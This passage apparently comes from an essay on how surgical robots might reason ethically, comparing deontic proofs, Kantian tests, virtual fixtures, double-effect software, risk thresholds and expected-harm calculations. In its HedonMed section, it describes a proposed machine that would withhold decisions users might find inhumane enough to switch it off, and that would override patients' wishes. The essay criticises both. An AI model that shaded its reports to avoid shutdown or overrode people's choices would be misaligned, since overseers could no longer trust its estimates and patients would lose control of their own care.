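| O* | Do not delay the drug and do not end life support | Yes |

Code O is the most instructive because the prover shows that it leaves the first robot's choice open, even though none of its rules is wrong. This kind of check would be valuable for a surgical code with hundreds of rules, since no human reader could be sure of spotting every omission.

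Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case. But a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. A robot could reason validly that it may cut a tube because the tube is the cystic duct, when the tube is actually the main bile duct. In surgery, most of the danger lies in such premises, which come from the camera and cannot be checked by a theorem prover.

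There is also a difficulty inside the logic, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found in 1963 and which happens to involve surgery. Four statements seem able to be true together:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
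4. Jones does not perform it.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the four statements produce a contradiction. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that acted on whatever it could prove permissible could prove it permissible to cut anything.

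Fixed duties become harder to follow when somebody has already failed in one, which is when a surgical robot would most need guidance. If a surgeon has nicked the bile duct, the robot needs to know what it ought to do given that mistake. Logics exist for these second-best duties, which apply once another duty has been broken, and in 2006 Bringsjord and his co-authors were trying to adapt and automate them. They also advised against putting robots into life-or-death situations for which nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

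### A Kantian machine

In both designs, people supply the duties. Immanuel Kant thought a rational agent could work out its duties for itself by asking whether it could will that everyone act on the same maxim. A maxim is an agent's rule of action, made up of a situation, an act and a purpose. If a machine could run that test, its designers would not have to foresee each duty.

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three readings of the test. On the "mere consistency" reading, the machine deduces actions from facts and rejects a maxim that leads to a contradiction. The "commonsense practical reasoning" reading uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. On the "coherency" reading, deliberation resembles revising beliefs, where a new belief has to fit with those already held.

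Checking a maxim only for internal consistency is not enough, as a surgical example shows. Suppose a robot considers the maxim "when an operation is running late, I will record a safety check that I have not made, to save time". If every robot did this, nobody would believe the records, and a false entry would no longer save any time. This looks like the contradiction Kant had in mind, but it appears only when the machine adds to the maxim facts about how hospitals use records and how staff react to false ones. A formal checker without those facts would pass the maxim.

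Commonsense reasoning could supply rules of thumb, such as "staff rely on safety records unless they have reason to doubt them", but the designer must then provide a great deal of knowledge about hospitals. On the coherency reading, the machine compares a new maxim with those it already accepts. When two clash, it still has to select which to give up, and a machine that started with bad maxims could reject a good one because it doesn't fit with them.

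The gallbladder case raises a further problem for Kant's consistency test. The maxim "when I am 95% sure of a duct, I will cut it, to finish the operation" passes, because a world in which every robot followed it would contain many more injured patients but no contradiction. The test therefore does not rule out option A, the one option that a fairly modest safety rule excludes. Kant had other principles, including a duty to help others and a ban on treating people merely as means, but a programmer would have to translate those too.

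### No-go zones and verified limits

Surgical engineering already has something close to a machine-readable duty. Bendel, in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, mentions that a surgical robot might work more or less autonomously within "very exactly defined limits of time and space". Engineers call a limit in space a virtual fixture or a no-go zone. The surgeon or the planning software marks a region on the scan, registration maps it onto the patient's body, and the control software keeps calculating the distance from the instrument to the boundary. As the instrument gets closer, the software reduces any movement towards the boundary, and at the boundary it allows only movement along it or away from it. In knee replacement with Stryker's Mako robot arm, for example, the surgeon guides the saw and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut.

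Geometric rules are much better suited to formal proof than a rule like "do no harm". Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues, in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm for a Surgical Robot* (2013), analysed a control algorithm of this kind using a logic for systems that combine software and physical motion. They proved that the existing algorithm was in general unsafe and described exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement and produced a machine-checked proof that it was safe for all possible inputs. Testing might have missed the original fault because tests cover only the movements that somebody tries.

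Such a proof still applies to a model of the robot and a boundary that somebody has placed. If registration is two millimetres out, or an artery has shifted since the scan, the instrument may cut the artery even though it stays outside the marked zone. This is another form of the weakness in Bringsjord's proofs, and it is less serious for bone than for soft tissue.

A no-go zone will sometimes stop a movement that would have been best for the patient. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason to accept this in AI systems generally. An AI that tries to commit mass murder might have correctly calculated that this maximises expected value, but it is far more likely to be badly misaligned, so an absolute prohibition is a sensible guardrail. Similarly, when a surgical robot calculates that the best path runs through a major artery, a sensing error is a more likely explanation than a real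 exception. How much more likely depends on the operation. In routine gallbladder surgery there is almost never a good reason to cut the main bile duct, but an absolute ban would often be wrong when a tumour lies against a vessel.

### Why "do not injure" cannot be the rule

Surgeons who write about robots often start from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws: a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Spillman and Sade (2014), in *I, Robotic Surgeon*, apply the laws to current systems by treating the robot's autonomy as the surgeon's. The First Law becomes a question about whether training in robotic surgery harms patients, the Second a duty to report malfunctions, and the Third a warning about conflicts of interest. These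 are sensible topics for surgeons, but none provides a method for a robot to make decisions.

Asimov's laws don't work as instructions to a surgical robot. The First Law forbids cutting the patient because that injures them, but it also forbids leaving a diseased gallbladder in place because that allows harm. More modern lists of rules have similar problems. Alaieri and Vellino cite ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not cause pain", "do not disable" and "do your duty". A surgeon whose duty is to amputate a gangrenous foot has to cause pain and disable the patient.

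Mansouri, Goher and Hosseini (2017), in *Ethical framework of assistive devices*, treat following duties too literally as part of deontology itself. In their example, an elderly man asks his robot for a painkiller to which he is allergic, and a robot bound by duty has to give it to him. The example is unfair to deontology, because no deontologist defends a duty to supply whatever a patient requests, but it is a useful warning to programmers, who can easily write "give the medicine when asked" and forget to add an exception for allergies.

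A usable rule for surgery has to mention consent and purpose, such as "do not injure the patient, except by a step that she has agreed to and serves her treatment". Even this rule does not cover unwanted injuries that surgeons foresee as possible, such as damage to a nearby nerve. Moral philosophers often handle these cases with the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a good act but not as the means to a good end.

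Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned the principle into software. HERA's input is a small causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and a positive or negative number for how good or bad each item is. The program permits an action under double effect if it meets five conditions:

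1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. Taken together, the consequences are more good than bad.

In one of their test cases, a care robot tells an unmotivated man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthier. The false belief scores −1 and his health +5, which meets the fifth condition. HERA still forbids the lie because the false belief is the means by which he gets healthy, which violates the fourth condition. Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one meets the conditions, because the one person's death is not what saves the five.

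An operation has the same structure as the lie. The surgeon wounds the patient, the wound gives access to the gallbladder, and removing the gallbladder restores her health. If the model scores the wound as a harm, the fourth condition forbids all surgery. The patient agreed to the wound, whereas Mr Smith did not agree to the lie, but none of the five conditions includes consent. A designer can account for consent by scoring a wound zero if it is on the consent form and negative otherwise. HERA would then permit the agreed removal of the gallbladder but forbid cutting out the growth on the bowel, which is not on the form, even if this would improve her health. These answers are roughly right, but they depend mostly on the designer's scoring.

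HERA also treats something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it, which can produce surprising results. In another test case, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three others by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this under double effect because he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as the cause of his death. By the same definition, a surgical robot that damaged a kidney that was going to fail anyway would not have caused its loss, regardless of whether the patient minded losing it sooner.

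HERA also includes a utilitarian principle and a principle that rejects an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. When the principles disagree, the robot can pause and ask a person. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to build the causal models by hand, which is a serious limit for an operation with thousands of small movements. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extend the approach from single actions to plans with several steps and analyse how much computation judging them requires.

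In the gallbladder case, injury to the main bile duct would be neither intended nor a means to anything, so option A passes every condition except perhaps the last, which depends on which duct the robot has found. HERA handles uncertainty about values by giving each of several models a probability and adding up the probabilities of those that permit the action. Uncertainty about causes was left for later work, but the same calculation would apply. Cutting is permissible in the model with the cystic duct, at 95%, and forbidden in the model with the main bile duct, at 5%. The probability that cutting is permissible is therefore 95%, and somebody still has to decide whether that is high enough.

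### Small risks that add up

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that there is no good answer to how much risk of breaking an absolute rule is acceptable. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) sets out the three possible answers. If any risk is too much, almost everything is forbidden, and a surgical robot could never cut. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies, because the robot is never completely sure which duct it has found. The remaining answer is to set a threshold, such as a 0.5% limit on the risk of cutting the wrong structure.

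The threshold leads to a paradox. Suppose a robot has to make two cuts, each with an independent 0.3% risk of hitting the wrong structure. Each cut is within the 0.5% limit, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.997², or about 0.6%, so the robot is allowed to make either cut but not both. In practice, the result depends on how the programmer divided up the operation. Software that checks one cut at a time will make both cuts, while software that checks the whole plan will reject it. Checking one cut at a time would also allow a hundred such cuts, with a total risk of about 26%.

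In Jackson and Smith's own example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier, but he accepts an absolute rule against killing anyone who endangers others innocently. He takes the rule to forbid shooting when the chance of innocence is above a certain limit. Each skier's chance of innocence is just below that limit, so he may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so he may not shoot both.

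Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints exist to protect individual people, so the risks to different people should not be added together. This helps justify a hospital using the same robot on a thousand patients who each face a 0.3% risk of injury, even though somebody will almost certainly be injured. It does not help with two cuts in the same patient, because she bears both risks.

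A robot could account for that point by keeping a risk budget for each patient. After a first cut at 0.3%, it would have about 0.2% left, too little for the second, so it would have to call a surgeon. This is workable, and probably better than checking each cut separately. But if the second cut matters more, perhaps because it stops a bleed, the robot should have saved its budget for it. Planning for this means comparing the benefits of the cuts, which goes beyond obeying a limit.

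Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* defends thresholds in a different way, by deriving them from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Under an absolute duty to leave the main bile duct whole, the possible results, from best to worst, are sparing the main bile duct when it was in danger, cutting the correct duct, stopping unnecessarily, and cutting the main bile duct. Let p be the probability that the duct the robot has found is the main bile duct. Stopping gives the best result with probability p and the third best otherwise. Cutting gives the second best with probability 1 − p and the worst otherwise. Stopping therefore dominates only if p is at least 1 − p, which means at least 50%.

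This gives a reason for the 50% threshold, but that threshold is far too lax for surgery, because dominance does not require the robot to stop when p is 5%. Tarsney admits that 50% is implausible for serious constraints, such as the one against punishing the innocent, and presents it as a minimum to which deontologists may add stricter principles.

He responds to the paradox by arguing that deontology judges each choice separately, so two permissible cuts are permissible together. He accepts the awkward consequence that the same total risk can be permissible when split across two choices but not when taken in one. For example, a robot that seals two vessels one after the other may proceed because it makes two choices at 0.3% risk each, but a robot whose stapler can only seal both at once may not, because it makes a single choice at 0.6%.

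Huemer also considers limiting the absolute ban to intended harm, as double effect suggests. Agents could then be certain of obeying the ban because they know their own intentions. He objects that people may have unconscious intentions. This objection is weaker for a robot like HERA's, because engineers can read its list of intentions. But the ban would help little in the gallbladder case, because the robot never intends to cut the main bile duct.

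*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes risk as probability from risk as departure from what is normal. When the anatomy is clear, the robot would cut the wrong duct only if something were abnormal, such as a rare extra duct. When inflammation hides the anatomy, the same mistake would need no special explanation. If neither of two cuts would go wrong in normal circumstances, then making both would not normally go wrong either, so the paradox does not arise. But the robot could then make a hundred clear cuts with a combined 26% chance of injury and still count as having taken no risk in the second sense, which few patients would accept.

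None of these replies justifies a limit of 0.5% rather than 5%. A designer who chooses 0.5% for the main bile duct and a looser limit for a small vein has presumably considered how bad each injury would be and what would be lost by stopping. Tarsney concedes that once the limit depends on both the probability and the seriousness of a violation, the theory comes closer to weighing expected outcomes and loses much of what made it deontological.

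## Estimating consequences

A consequentialist robot weighs the likely results of its actions at each decision, rather than relying on a limit its designer set in advance. It lists the actions it could take, predicts the possible outcomes of each, and assigns every outcome a probability and a value. It then takes the action with the highest expected value.

### Expected harm

When all the values are harms, the total is the expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For an action a with n possible outcomes,

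EH(a) = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where h₁ is the harm of one outcome, p₁ is its probability if the robot does a, and so on for the rest. The robot picks the action with the lowest expected harm. In the gallbladder case, the sums are short:

| Option | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: cut now | 0.05 × 60 | 3.0 |
| B: remove only part of the gallbladder | 4 | 4.0 |
| C: call a surgeon | 1 + 0.01 × 60 | 1.6 |

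So the robot calls a surgeon. If a clearer view raised its confidence to 99%, the expected harm of cutting would be 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 units and the robot would cut, though the 99.5% rule would still forbid it. The robot switches from calling to cutting when its error risk p falls below about 2.7%, the point where 60p = 1.6. These figures assume that the surgeon's error risk stays at 1%. A clearer view would probably help the surgeon too, but the delay in calling even an infallible surgeon adds 1 unit of harm, so at 99% confidence the robot would still cut.

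Defenders of fixed thresholds had trouble explaining why the limit should be 0.5% and not 5%. Here the limit follows from the harm of the injury and the expected loss from the best alternative, and it changes when they do. Suppose the robot is unsure about a small vein, and injuring it would count as a loss of 2 units. Calling a surgeon then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.02 units, so the robot should call only if its risk of error is above 51%.

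The paradox about small risks also goes away. Two cuts that each carry a 0.3% risk to the main bile duct have an expected harm of 0.18 units each, or about 0.36 together. A stapler that seals both vessels at once with a 0.6% risk also has an expected harm of 0.36 units. The robot therefore reaches the same verdict however the programmer divides the operation, and it can accept the second cut if that cut benefits the patient by more than 0.18 units.

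Overconfident software is as much a problem for this calculation as for the 99.5% rule. The calculation also treats a 5% chance of losing 60 units as equal to a certain loss of 3, but a patient who dreads a lasting injury may consider the 5% chance worse.

Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's processing into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternative actions, selecting one and carrying it out. They place the ethics in the generating and selecting stages. They add that when there are many options, a utilitarian robot might find the best action and still seem wrong to people who cannot follow such a long calculation. In the gallbladder case, the robot could explain its choice by displaying the table above, but a robot that compares thousands of small movements has no explanation that short.

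### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's minimally ethical robot, which Sharkey regards as mere collision avoidance, implements much of this in a physical machine. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call its central part a consequence engine. This is a simulator linked to the robot that models the robot and its surroundings. The engine runs through the robot's possible next actions, predicts where each would leave the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

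Their worked example has a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A short rule then determines the action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this example, it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person at low speed before she reaches the hole. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. Winfield explains on Robohub that it works as a "governor", which blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest.

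The team tested the design with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One e-puck had the consequence engine. Another stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. With no one to rescue, the robot steered around the hole in every run. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its own route, drove close enough to make the stand-in swerve away, and then went on to its goal, again in every run.

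The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. In 33 runs reported on Winfield's blog (2014), the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It often had time to save one but failed because it started towards one stand-in and then turned to the other. Its successes depended on small chance differences in position and timing that made the danger to one stand-in show up first. The team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should choose it.

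The dithering reflects a faulty estimate more than a moral dilemma. The engine recalculated every half second without any record of its last choice, so its estimates left out the time lost by turning back. Each turn could seem reasonable by itself even though the whole sequence was worse than driving straight to either stand-in. A surgical robot moving between two bleeding vessels would need to compare whole plans, including the time spent changing instruments or direction.

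The engine predicts only one future for each action, which is a more serious gap for surgery. It assumes that the stand-in will keep moving in a straight line at its present speed, and it corrects any error at the next half-second update. Suppose a surgical robot did the same and simulated only the most likely anatomy, in which the tube is the cystic duct. Cutting would then score 0, partial removal 4 and calling a surgeon 1, so the robot would cut. The calculation would leave out the 5% chance of disaster, and no later update could undo the cut. The ten-second horizon is also too short, because a bile duct injury may be discovered only days after the operation.

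*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a second version of the engine, on small humanoid Nao robots, that simulated only a sample of the options. A surgical robot would also have to sample, since an instrument can move in far more than 30 ways. To address the worry that the engine might not select the most ethical option, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, replaced its numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it, then used formal verification to check the choices. As with Bringsjord's proofs, the guarantee holds only if the robot's predictions are right.

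According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), when Winfield asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether such a robot counts as ethical, she said it does in a limited sense. She reasoned that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered. Winfield classes it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because it must follow its harm-minimising rules and cannot justify a decision afterwards.

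### HedonMed

The consequence engine scores only physical danger. Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock, in their chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, want a medical machine to consider everything that affects people's happiness. They call their theory satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It is hedonistic because it counts only happiness as good in itself, and act utilitarian because it judges each act by its own results. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough, without searching for the best one. They apply the theory to machines by arguing that humans have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as humans.

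Satisficing suits surgery in one respect, because it takes into account the time and effort spent gathering information and calculating. A robot that spent five minutes of anaesthesia looking for a slightly better angle would do badly by this standard. But someone has to define "good enough". If the limit were 2 units of expected harm in the gallbladder case, only calling a surgeon would qualify. If it were 3.5, cutting would qualify too, and the theory would permit either. Lucas and Comstock call a decision adequate if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. Few decisions in surgery would pass, since every option may leave the patient worse off. They end the chapter by saying that such machines will have only the duty "to produce the greatest good", which sounds like maximising rather than satisficing.

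Their imagined agent, HedonMed, would consider all the relevant facts about a patient's body and mind, work out which actions satisfice, and take one of them. They expect it to avoid human weaknesses such as tiring, favouring relatives and stopping calculations early. It would start from the judgments of medical and ethical experts, as other systems do, but could depart from them as evidence about people's welfare accumulated. This is their main disagreement with the Andersons, whose robot weighs a set of duties.

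HedonMed would respect patient autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives, but it would override a patient on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. Lucas and Comstock defend this by saying that no informed and reasonable person would accept a loss of autonomy that was not in her best interests overall. That is probably true, but it does not show that she would accept a loss that was in her interests. HedonMed would remove the growth that the robot finds on the patient's bowel if doing so now would spare her a second anaesthetic and she would probably be only mildly upset to learn of it. Many patients would say that the decision was theirs even if the robot had predicted their welfare correctly.

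Lucas and Comstock admit that a full calculation of consequences will often be impossible, so they draw on the philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism. It separates critical thinking, which finds the act with the best consequences when time and information are plentiful, from everyday thinking, which relies on simple moral rules. Hare argues that people should teach themselves and their children to follow these rules, because the rules have developed over time to steer people towards good results. Gary Varner, an interpreter of Hare, calls them intuitive level system (ILS) rules.

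If HedonMed's internal clock showed that it could not finish calculating in time, it would act on an ILS rule. In one of the chapter's examples, a hospice patient's relatives disagree about morphine. Until someone has gathered and weighed all the facts, the patient may reasonably rely on a rule such as taking what the doctor prescribes. HedonMed would treat such a rule as a stopgap and replace its answer once the calculation was complete. That works for morphine, since a patient can stop taking it, but a surgical robot cannot take back a cut. Its fallback rules would therefore need as much care as its calculations, and it would rely mostly on those rules in an emergency.

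HedonMed would also have to keep its users' confidence. Lucas and Comstock say that if it predicted that a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch HedonMed off, it would have a decisive reason not to return that decision. They mean this as reassurance, but it could equally be a reason for concern, because a surgeon would not know whether a recommendation was the machine's real estimate or one adjusted to be acceptable. It would be safer for the machine to report its real estimate and leave the surgeon free to reject it.

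No one has built HedonMed. Lucas and Comstock wrote in 2015 that the technology did not exist, and they thought it reasonable to begin with a machine that followed ILS rules by default.

### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that moral values can be expressed as numbers. Lucas and Comstock give the example of a man who arrives 15 minutes late for his friend's wedding and offers 15 dollars in compensation. The friend would be right to take offence, and a larger sum would not help. Lucas and Comstock reply that the problem is not unique to utilitarians, because every attempt to program ethics has to put numbers on values. They add that people can often do this when pressed. A patient asked to rate her pain from 1 to 10 may find the question strange, but she usually settles on a number or a range.

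A robot often needs only a range of values for how bad an outcome is. With the other figures in the gallbladder case unchanged, calling a surgeon is the best option as long as the harm of an injury to the main bile duct is between 25 and 300 units. People can therefore agree on the decision even if some think the injury is ten times as bad as an incomplete operation and others think it is fifty times as bad. At 97% confidence they might disagree, because the robot should then cut if the harm is below 50 units and call if it is above. A robot could vary the values itself and ask for help whenever a modest change would reverse its choice. This does not answer the objection that bodily injury and lost time have no common measure, though surgeons trade one against the other whenever they decide how long to spend on a careful dissection.

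Another difficulty is that consequences go on indefinitely. In their own chapter, van Rysewyk and Pontier note that a utilitarian machine would have to compute the effects of each available rule on everyone it touches, including side effects far in the future. They suggest that this may be a practical limit, which greater computing power could partly overcome. More power would help the robot simulate tissue, but not predict whether a patient will take up running next year, because it lacks the necessary facts. However, a choice between three options depends only on the differences between them, so the robot can ignore effects that are the same under all three. For the remaining effects, hospital records can supply averages, such as how often patients need a second operation after partial removal.

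A more serious objection is that consequentialism permits sacrificing an innocent person whenever others gain enough. The editors accept that this follows from the theory. They suggest that a machine might do better in the long run by following a procedure that rules out such acts in general than by calculating each case, but they doubt that this speculation would reassure many critics. Lucas and Comstock insist that every person counts equally, but this does not answer the objection, because a calculation that counts everyone equally can still favor sacrificing one of them.

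The first step of the mechanism gives surgical patients some protection, because the robot can choose only among the actions on its list. No sensible designer would include taking a healthy kidney for a patient in the next room, so the patient is safe from the philosophers' worst examples. However, this protection comes from a prohibition that the designer imposes before any calculation starts.

Consequentialists can also reply that the robot with the best results might be one that never estimates them. According to the editors, most consequentialist philosophers use good consequences as the standard of what is right, not as a method of deciding. A person, for example, might produce better results by keeping promises out of habit than by calculating the value of each one. The robot's designers would do the estimating instead, by comparing different rules over thousands of simulated or recorded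 operations.

The 99.5% rule could turn out better in such a comparison. At a reported confidence of 99%, it makes the robot call a surgeon, with an estimated harm of 1.6 units, instead of cutting, with an estimated harm of 0.6, which seems worse. But if robots that report 99% confidence are wrong more than 2.7% of the time, calling is better, and the strict rule is right by the consequentialist's own standard. Designers could check this by comparing the robots' reports with what surgeons later found. A deontologist and a consequentialist might then install the same software and disagree only if new data showed that a looser limit would injure fewer patients.

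### Whose welfare counts

The gallbladder calculation includes only harm to the patient, but utilitarianism gives no reason to exclude harm to others. Lucas and Comstock take two positions on how to weigh other people's welfare and do not reconcile them. They begin by saying that medical machines must always put their own patients' welfare first if people are to trust them. Later they say that their theory weighs each person's welfare equally, so a doctor should leave Paul in tolerable pain if relieving it would use up a drug that Peter needs to survive.

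Suppose the surgeon whom the robot would call is about to start on another patient, and the interruption would cause that patient 2 units of harm. An impartial robot would add this harm to option C, raising its total from 1.6 to 3.6, so cutting now, at 3.0, becomes the best choice. Any harm to other people above 1.4 units would have the same effect. The patient on the table would then face a 5% risk of serious injury instead of 1%, so that someone else could avoid a delay. She probably did not expect this when she agreed to the operation, and she is unconscious and cannot object.

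Deontologists can argue that the robot should ignore everyone except its patient, since in many of their theories a carer has special obligations to the person in his or her care. Van Rysewyk and Pontier remark that strict utilitarianism allows no such partiality, and that companion and care robots may need it. A two-level utilitarian can reach much the same conclusion by considering how patients would react. If they feared that a robot might trade their safety for a shorter waiting list, they would avoid surgery or demand human surgeons, and many would be worse off.

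Theatre time and surgeons are scarce, and a robot that considers only the patient on the table will overuse both. Hospitals already weigh patients' needs against each other when they draw up the day's operating list and decide how many surgeons to keep free. The people who make those plans could reasonably keep doing this, while the robot minimises harm to the patient it is operating on. If an emergency next door justified an exception, a person who could see both patients should make it.

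### What people expect of robots

Public expectations affect whether patients will accept a robot that calculates consequences, though they do not settle which method is right. Most of the research on these expectations uses versions of the trolley problem. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. These were the first to compare how people morally judge humans and robots. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so.

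*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) repeated the work in Japan and the United States. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train with four miners aboard. Switching the train to a side track will save the four but kill a miner working there. In a harsher version, intervening means opening a chute that drops a load of coal and a worker onto the track. Participants said whether intervening was morally permissible, then learned what the agent did and rated its blame on a sliding scale. The table shows the share who considered intervening permissible, and includes the team's reanalysis of data from 127 people in the 2015 study.

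| Sample and story | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch (2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, switch | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |

Only the Japanese samples show a clear difference. The gap in the 2015 data is small enough to be due to chance, and Americans given the chute story showed no preference for robots that intervene. Komatsu and colleagues also mention replications by Scheutz and Malle in which people applied indistinguishable norms to humans and robots. Those replications were part of a series with more than 3,000 American participants. The evidence that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans is therefore weak in the United States and somewhat stronger in Japan.

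The difference in blame has held up better. In the chute experiment, whose final analysis included 1,134 people, robots that did nothing received an average blame score of 23.7, against 14.3 for humans who did nothing. The scores for intervening were almost equal, at 42.4 for robots and 41.2 for humans. The results from the American participants were inconclusive on their own, but earlier American studies had found the same pattern. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to kill, but less easily why a robot would.

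People blamed the robot that opened the chute far more than the robot that did not, although the scores above are sometimes misread as a demand for action. In three other studies, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, so which one people blame more seems to depend on the story. In the chute experiment, 25% of the American and 19% of the Japanese participants who read about a robot refused to judge it, saying that it was only a machine or that its programmers were to blame.

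*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites the conclusion, drawn from more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, however, which had 3,752 participants, outcomes were not all that mattered. When doing nothing was not an option, people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that saved more lives by rescuing the two people who had caused the accident. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and not on whether the agent was a human or a machine.

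The trolley stories are hard to apply to the gallbladder case because they have certain outcomes and several possible victims, while a surgical robot usually faces uncertain outcomes for one patient. They are most relevant to a robot that stops and does nothing while a vessel bleeds, which people may blame more than a surgeon who hesitated in the same way. Calling for help is different from doing nothing, and the trolley stories do not include that option.

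Many people would prefer that machines did not make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found this aversion in nine studies covering driving, legal, medical and military choices, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. However, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a higher average preference for AI when the task was to check that others followed moral rules (46.9) than when it was to make moral decisions (34.5). Participants often explained that an AI has no ulterior motives. On that evidence, patients may more readily accept software that estimates the harm of a surgeon's next cut and warns the surgeon when it is high than a robot that uses the same estimate to make the cut itself.

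## Weighing duties that conflict

Fixed duties give a robot no guidance when two of them conflict, and a robot that minimises expected harm may override what the patient wants. In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a theory that lies between these two approaches. He held that people have several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, and that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Results matter because doing good is one of the duties, but so do promises and a patient's refusal.

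### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) list Ross's seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for past wrongs), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement (developing one's own abilities).

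Suppose a surgeon has promised to operate in person, but a colleague could do the operation more safely. Fidelity favours keeping the promise, and non-maleficence favours handing the operation over. Ross thought that neither duty always outweighs the other, but that one of them will be stronger in the particular case. He offered no method for finding out which, beyond the judgment of thoughtful people. In a passage quoted in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018), he compared the moral convictions of such people to the sense-perceptions on which natural science rests.

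Anderson and colleagues object that people who rely on intuition can justify whatever they already want to do by calling the convenient duty the most important. They require an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with ethicists' intuitions, and they argue that Ross's theory can fail all four requirements without a decision procedure. The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, since Ross held that only one duty finally binds in each case. But the theory is certainly incomplete, and this is worse for a robot than for a surgeon, because a robot has no trained moral judgment to fall back on.

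### What MedEthEx learned from four cases

The three researchers had first written a utilitarian program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, it multiplied a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added the results. They gave up utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five, but they kept the idea that how large a good or harm is should count.

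Their next program, MedEthEx, advises health workers only on the dilemma of whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It uses three of the four principles of medical ethics, leaving out justice. It also distinguishes fully autonomous refusals from others. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or an irrational fear.

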